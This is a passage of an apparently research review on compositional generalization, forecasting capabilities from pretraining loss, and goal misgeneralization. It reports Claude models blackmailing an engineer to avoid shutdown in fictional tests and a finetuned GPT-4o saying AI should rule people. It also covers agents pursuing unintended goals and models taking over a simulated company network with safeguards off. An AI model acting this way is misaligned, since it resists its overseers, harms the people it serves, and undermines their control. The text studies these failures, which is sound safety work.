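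Scale without coverage seems to help much less. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two properties of a picture, such as the color and shape of an object. They controlled n, the number of values each property has, and k, the number of values of the other property that each value is paired with in training. With three colors, three shapes and k = 2, the training set contains six of the nine combinations.

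In that setting, the networks were almost perfect on the six familiar combinations, but their accuracy dropped by 27–95% on the other three. This range seems to be for the harder property in each dataset, because accuracy on at least one property in each fell by only 3–17%. If anything, these results understate the drop, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

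Drops of 60–80% remained even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations. However, Uselis and colleagues ran this experiment with k = 1, so each color appeared with only one shape. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, the label "red" could refer to either the color or the shape, and adding more red circles doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The experiment is good evidence that quantity can't replace variety in this extreme case, but it doesn't show how much quantity helps when the data are moderately varied.

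More variety did help. As Uselis and colleagues put more of the possible combinations into training, the networks went through three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Can a simple classifier read the properties from the network's internal state? | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 10% | poorly | about chance |
| 25–75% | yes | 60–80% |
| over 75% | yes | above 90% on most datasets |

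The middle row shows another case of a network representing the parts without reliably combining them. In the last phase, the internal state for a combination was close to the sum of one vector per property. Pretrained image models had some of this structure and outperformed networks trained from scratch, but they still needed varied combinations to generalize reliably.

A robot experiment suggests that generalization depends on more than the share of possible combinations seen in training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of new commands with six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on only 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The larger vocabulary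 gave it 60 training commands and the smaller one 16, so each verb appeared in about ten different commands instead of four. Seeing a word in more contexts gives a learner more evidence about what the word contributes by itself. But because the larger vocabulary also meant more training commands overall, the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### The theoretical limits of coverage

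How much coverage a network needs depends on how it represents combinations. If the vector for each combination is exactly the sum of a color vector and a shape vector, a few examples determine the rest:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

The red and square parts cancel, leaving blue and circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that with such representations, two combinations per value can be enough for perfect generalization, provided the vectors are sufficiently independent. The observed pairs must also link all the colors and shapes. If red and blue appeared only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, the data would not determine how the two groups' vectors relate.

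Additive structure can make very sparse data sufficient, but in the experiments this structure appeared only after training on most of the combinations, so a developer can't count on getting it from two combinations per value.

Training data cannot feasibly cover most of the possible longer combinations. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 operations on colored shapes in a grid, such as moving or rotating them, which can form 784 ordered pairs but about 17 million sequences of five. Networks that did well on familiar sequences consistently failed on new ones, and larger networks were not much better. However, the networks had only about a million parameters, so these results are weak evidence against Redhardt and colleagues' claim that scale can lead to compositional generalization.

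He and colleagues note that coverage may also be insufficient in principle, citing *Characterizing pattern matching and its limits on compositional task structures* (Chang and colleagues, 2026). Chang and colleagues examined a learner that generalizes only by noticing when two inputs are interchangeable. If it has seen that the director's birth year and nationality are the same for *Jaws* and *E.T.*, and then learns the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, it can give the same answer for *E.T.* One shared answer could be a coincidence, so the inference gets safer with each further question that has the same answer for both films. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the number of such shared contexts predicted well which new combinations a model would get right.

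This method fails when an input affects the answer in two ways. Answering "Was the film's director born in the country where the film takes place?" requires both the director and the setting. Two films by the same director can have different answers, so the learner has no evidence that the director is a common intermediate step. Chang and colleagues found that models had trouble with such tasks, and that writing out the steps reduced the data they needed but did not remove the problem. The result is a limit on pattern matching, and a model that learns in some other way might not have this limit.

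### Falling loss and what it predicts

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that many people read as a forecast of new capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training.

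The evaluation organization METR analyzed the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

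Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict its abilities, because the loss is an average over all tokens and an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is the answer to a hard calculation. A model that raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 99% has learned to do the calculation, but its loss falls by only 0.0046, about a fifth of the average yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

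The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

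According to Techkoll, METR found an acceleration in the loss but not in two broad capability indexes. METR researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which affects the indexes but not the loss.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace, and would have taken almost three years at the earlier pace. These estimates give a rough date for reaching 0.70 but don't indicate what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI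 risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The date is uncertain too. OpenAI's test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements in quick succession. If so, part of the acceleration would be a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating the recent trend would overestimate future progress.

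### Forecasting abilities directly

Researchers can instead extrapolate from tests of what models can do, but their predictions can depend on which test they use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was based on programming tasks in which models got five attempts and no outside tools.

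Forecasts are also commonly based on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly until its horizon reached 30 minutes and then slow down.

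Benchmark tasks may also be easier than real tasks of the same length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from a capability index with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. One would expect some gap because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but gaps this large make the extrapolations a poor guide to what a model can do at work.

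### A simulated network that went from unbroken to always broken

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an especially abrupt change in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so without help in every run they completed. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

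Part of the explanation may be that breaking into a network takes many steps, and the chances of success at each step multiply. If it took 20 independent steps, a model with an 80% success rate per step would succeed about 1% of the time, and one with 99.5% would succeed about 90% of the time. But the second model would make 40 times fewer mistakes per step, which would itself be a remarkable improvement. The older model may instead have lacked a single skill that every route into the network requires, in which case it could have failed every time despite being good at all the other steps. Both new models did original security research during the test, which would fit the second explanation.

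The test conditions may also have contributed. The models worked with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same access, the two results are not fully comparable.

Success rates on the whole task can't distinguish these explanations. Recording where each of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts stopped would help, because a missing skill would end them all at the same point, while many small errors would end them at different points.

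## Goal misgeneralization and what compositional tests say about it, 2022–2026

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers never intended, even though they rewarded the right behavior throughout training. A forecast of what a model can do therefore doesn't indicate what it will use the ability for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that learned simple video games by reinforcement learning.

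This section uses "goal" in the behavioral sense of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). A model has a goal in some setting if its behavior there amounts to doing a particular task well, even if it does not represent the goal internally or want anything.

### Three ways to miss a coin

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. An agent might miss the coin on a new level for three quite different reasons:

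| Failure | What earns the reward in training | What the agent does on the new level |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified reward | reaching the end of the level, although the designers want the coin | runs past the coin to the end and gets the full reward |
| Incompetence | the coin | falls into lava or gets stuck |
| Goal misgeneralization | the coin | avoids every obstacle, runs past the coin to the end and gets no reward |

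The first and third agents behave identically but need different remedies. Correcting the reward would help with the first but not the third, whose reward was already correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

Langosco and colleagues separated the third failure from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it is following a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid, their method gave the goal explanation a probability of 99.99% when an agent went reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 7% when an agent got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so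 in the video games they relied on watching the agents.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little prompting or finetuning would get the model to do the task.

### What the agents learned

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, which varied widely, so the agents could not memorize a sequence of moves. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still got the coin slightly more often than they would have if it were invisible, so they had not learned to ignore it entirely.

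"Run to the end" could mean several things. One part of the training algorithm chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward lies ahead. The reward-estimating part gave high estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the action-choosing part had learned "move right", the reward-estimating part had learned something like "get to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

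Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so a very small penalty was enough to change what the agents learned. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned the correct goal without ever seeing a reward for a misplaced coin. But that agent kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, so it had more information than Langosco and colleagues' agents.

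Goal misgeneralization can occur even when two goals don't coincide perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right. The agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese could appear anywhere within a small region there, and stopped doing so only when the region was quite large.

Their keys-and-chests game is another imperfect case. An agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how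 many it was carrying.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game to distinguish levels that can reveal the wrong goal from levels that mostly can't. An agent that values keys for their own sake loses little reward in a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, because it needs every key anyway. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for seven keys it will never use.

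### Asking "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralization can occur outside games and even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten solved examples of a simple task. The model had to ask the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as "j + o − 6" and then calculate the result. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

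Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. With no unknowns, as in "6 + 2", it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer. This behavior is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering, which fits all ten examples as well as the intended goal does. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. That instruction specified the correct behavior in this case, but the model followed the pattern in the examples instead.

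Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments resembles the productivity tests because the agent has to continue for longer than it did in training. In a grid world, agents collect apples for reward, lose reward when monsters catch them, and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable then. In 200-step games, an agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games was enough to fix this.

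Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. They acknowledge that the examples therefore show it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

### When training cannot tell two goals apart

In all these cases, an agent could do well in training by pursuing any of at least two goals, and only a new situation separated them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same strategies are best for both in every training situation. Suppose the environment is ambiguous in this way, and that in some situation outside training the best strategies for the second goal do very badly by the first. Then a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training may produce one that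 pursues the second goal.

The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, and it proves only that a bad outcome is possible. Its weak point as a description of real training is the assumption that the method favors none of the equally good agents over the others. The CoinRun agents all learned much the same thing, so their training clearly did favor one goal, and it was the wrong one. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that ambiguity alone isn't enough to predict which goal a model will learn. That depends on which solutions are easiest for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favor goals that involve simpler features or bring reward more often, as keys do compared with chests.

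Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and every training label is right. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies get a perfect score until the model sees a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer had made predictable mistakes during training, the outcome would be worse, because a perfectly trained model would have to imitate the engineer to get the best score.

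Developers can add training situations that separate the goals, as with the 2% of CoinRun levels, but they have to think of those situations first. Shah and colleagues stress how many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic. They also suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This could mean asking very often, and it fails if all the models have learned the same shortcut. Developers could also inspect a model's internal computation, which could distinguish two models that behave identically. Friedl and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since it covers only methods that choose between agents by their behavior.

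### CoinRun and PCFG SET side by side

The five tests on PCFG SET score only output strings, and none of the six types of generalization in the GenBench taxonomy concerns what a system is trying to achieve. The comparison that follows is an inference from separate lines of research, and the researchers did not draw it themselves.

CoinRun fits the GenBench axes fairly well. Moving the coin is a covariate shift, because the agent sees different images while the right action for each image stays the same. The locus is train–test, a program generates all the data, and the motivation seems best classified as intrinsic, since the question is whether the agent learned the intended task. Robustness is the closest type, because the coin's position was an accidental pattern in the training data, much like the word "not" in contradictory sentence pairs. The card for PCFG SET's systematicity test has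 the same values on every axis except type.

The GenBench taxonomy doesn't fit goal misgeneralization perfectly, because it describes datasets, while an agent's actions determine what it sees next. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to chop down trees that grow back more slowly as fewer remain. It became good enough to clear nearly all of them, which put it in a situation that its earlier experience had not covered.

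A GenBench card also describes an experiment but not its outcome. An agent that falls into lava and one that skillfully runs past the coin would get the same card, although the CoinRun experiment is mainly about the difference between them.

On PCFG SET, networks seem to have learned some pairs of functions as single units. In both the SCAN and CoinRun experiments, the training data fit more than one solution, and the networks often learned one that failed outside the training data. Adding a few dozen longer commands with "jump" to the training data reduced the problem in SCAN, roughly as moving the coin in a few training levels did in CoinRun.

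A network that lacks a chunk for "swap repeat" mostly just gets the answer wrong, which is closer to incompetence than to goal misgeneralization. SCAN has a better parallel. Korrel and colleagues' network had seen "around" only next to "left", and it then turned left whenever a command contained "around", correctly carrying out the wrong instruction.

A good score on a compositional test doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agents handled new arrangements of familiar obstacles well, which is at least loosely a compositional ability, but they used it to reach the wrong place.

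### What 108 maze agents pursued

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the color than the shape. Neither choice is clearly right, since the training data never separated the two features. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale and tried to predict them from an agent's training history.

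Brown and Young's agents moved through small mazes, each with one goal object. The 12 objects combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then further trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

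In the tests, every maze contained two objects. A new color and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first. For an agent trained on a single object, 253 of the pairs don't include that object, so training didn't directly indicate what to do with them.

The choices might have been haphazard. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

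P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the agent should reach A first about 64% of the time. No set of scores could describe circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and excludes pairs where the agent had hardly any preference. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly coherent, although nothing in training required this.

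Shape generally mattered more than color in Brown and Young's experiments, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The conflict is less surprising given that the strength of a preference depended on the particular feature. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. Black, the color of the maze walls, was the least preferred feature. It would be risky to assume that agents would prefer shape in other environments.

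### How early goals persist

Agents trained in two stages generally kept the preferences they learned in the first. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither appeared in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red even more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already find the new goal by its color, so learning the shape would have helped it little.

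Brown and Young's method for predicting all this, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features. The matrix S describes how readily the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one affects the others. The method then simulates training on these ten numbers alone, by adjusting them step by step to make reaching the goal more likely. With no second object in the maze, and if the adjustment runs to completion, each stage changes w as follows:

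w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Learning stops at a value of 1/τ. Training divides the value that the goal object is missing among the object's features, and features the agent learns quickly get more of it.

Suppose that the agent learns all features equally fast and independently, that it starts from zero, and that learning stops at a value of 2:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
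| Red diamonds only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Its value must rise by 1 to match the reward, so red and cross each gain 0.5. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent ends up valuing red diamonds at 2.5 and red crosses at 2, so in this simplified case it prefers its old goal to its current one.

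The real model has 57 parameters, including the entries of S, and uses the same values for all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler versions. The loss measures how far predicted choices are from actual ones for agents held out of the fitting, so lower is better. The last column uses versions fitted to all the agents and excludes games in which the agent reached neither object.

| Prediction based on | Loss | Preferred object predicted correctly |
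|---|---|---|
| the full training history | 0.153 | 79% |
| the same stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 79% |
| the last stage only | 0.207 | 72% |
| nothing (equal probabilities) | 0.368 | – |

Knowing what the agents trained on in the first stage clearly helps, but knowing which stage came first hardly does, even though Brown and Young found strong order effects for goals that share a feature. For most of these agents, the content of training seems to matter more than its order.

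The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, a compositional assumption about goals that resembles the additive representations in Uselis and colleagues' image experiments. The assumption is only roughly true. When Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices, the loss was 0.125 with one value per feature and 0.092 with a separate value for every object. Some preferences therefore depended on a particular combination of color and shape.

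Brown and Young tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent. They hope to extend the method to large AI models, which also go through several stages of training, but a language model's values have no obvious equivalent of the four shapes and three colors in their experiments.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The finetuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should rule over people, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data said they wanted the flawed code for a computer security class.

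This isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, since the training rewarded bad behavior, but the same kind of ambiguity could explain it. The original data fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". The version with the security class used the same code but made the second reading much less plausible.

### Which alignment training carries over

Developers want the reverse, where a small amount of training in good behavior has broad effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such training at Anthropic. Some earlier Claude models had behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over three such tests.

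| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

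The first result is surprisingly weak, given that every example showed an AI resisting nearly the same temptation. The last two rows have similar scores, but the advice data are much less like the test, because the user has the dilemma and the AI takes no action itself, so a good score after training on advice is better evidence of generalization. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader set of automated audits, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't reduce misbehavior on audits held out by Kutasov and colleagues. They warn that training on similar dilemmas can hide a problem by removing the behavior that the test detects.

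They conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior often works better than showing it the behavior alone. Their data suggest a competing explanation. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions consisted of advice about ethical dilemmas, so the careful wording and consistent principles of the final answers may matter as much as the reasons they include.

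Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behavior took place in ordinary chats, without the software tools agents use. Adding tool descriptions to those chats substantially reduced misbehavior in the agent tests, even though the tools were irrelevant to the users' requests. The lack of tools was a fixed feature of training, like the coin's position at the end of the level. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a different name, so its good behavior depended partly on the name "Claude".

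In a further experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from a related method. Before the final stages of training, OpenAI trained a model on documents that portray AI as either aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Still, the contrast shows that Brown and Young's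 finding about early goals can't be assumed to hold for language models.

Anthropic's researchers consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team now works partly on anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment.

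### Whether better composition would make models safer

Better compositional generalization could plausibly reduce these failures. No developer can train a model on every situation in which honesty or restraint matters, so the model has to combine values learned in some situations with skills learned in others. Claude 4's failures could be described as failures to do this. It had learned to avoid harm in chats and to use tools in other tasks, but it did not reliably avoid harm while using tools. If that description is right, the failure resembles the missing function pairs on PCFG SET, and a model that composed better would have needed less additional training. Kutasov and colleagues instead suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to how AIs behave in the fiction in its training data.

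*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. If the evaluations are wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Techniques that normally improve generalization could then be useless or harmful.

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows the harm a skilled agent can do when it has the wrong goal. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around every obstacle, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside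 down, it got stuck and did little harm.

These two arguments apply to different models. Better compositional ability should help a model whose values are right but tied too closely to familiar situations, and it should make a model with the wrong goal more dangerous. The two models can look the same in training, so developers may not know which one they have. Benchmarks such as SCAN and PCFG SET can show whether a network recombines what it has learned, but identifying its goal requires situations like the misplaced coin, in which the intended goal and the likely alternatives lead to different actions.

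None of these experiments measured how the two effects balance. Researchers could do so by training networks that differ in compositional ability on the same ambiguous task, then testing which goal each network pursues and how much damage the wrong goal does.
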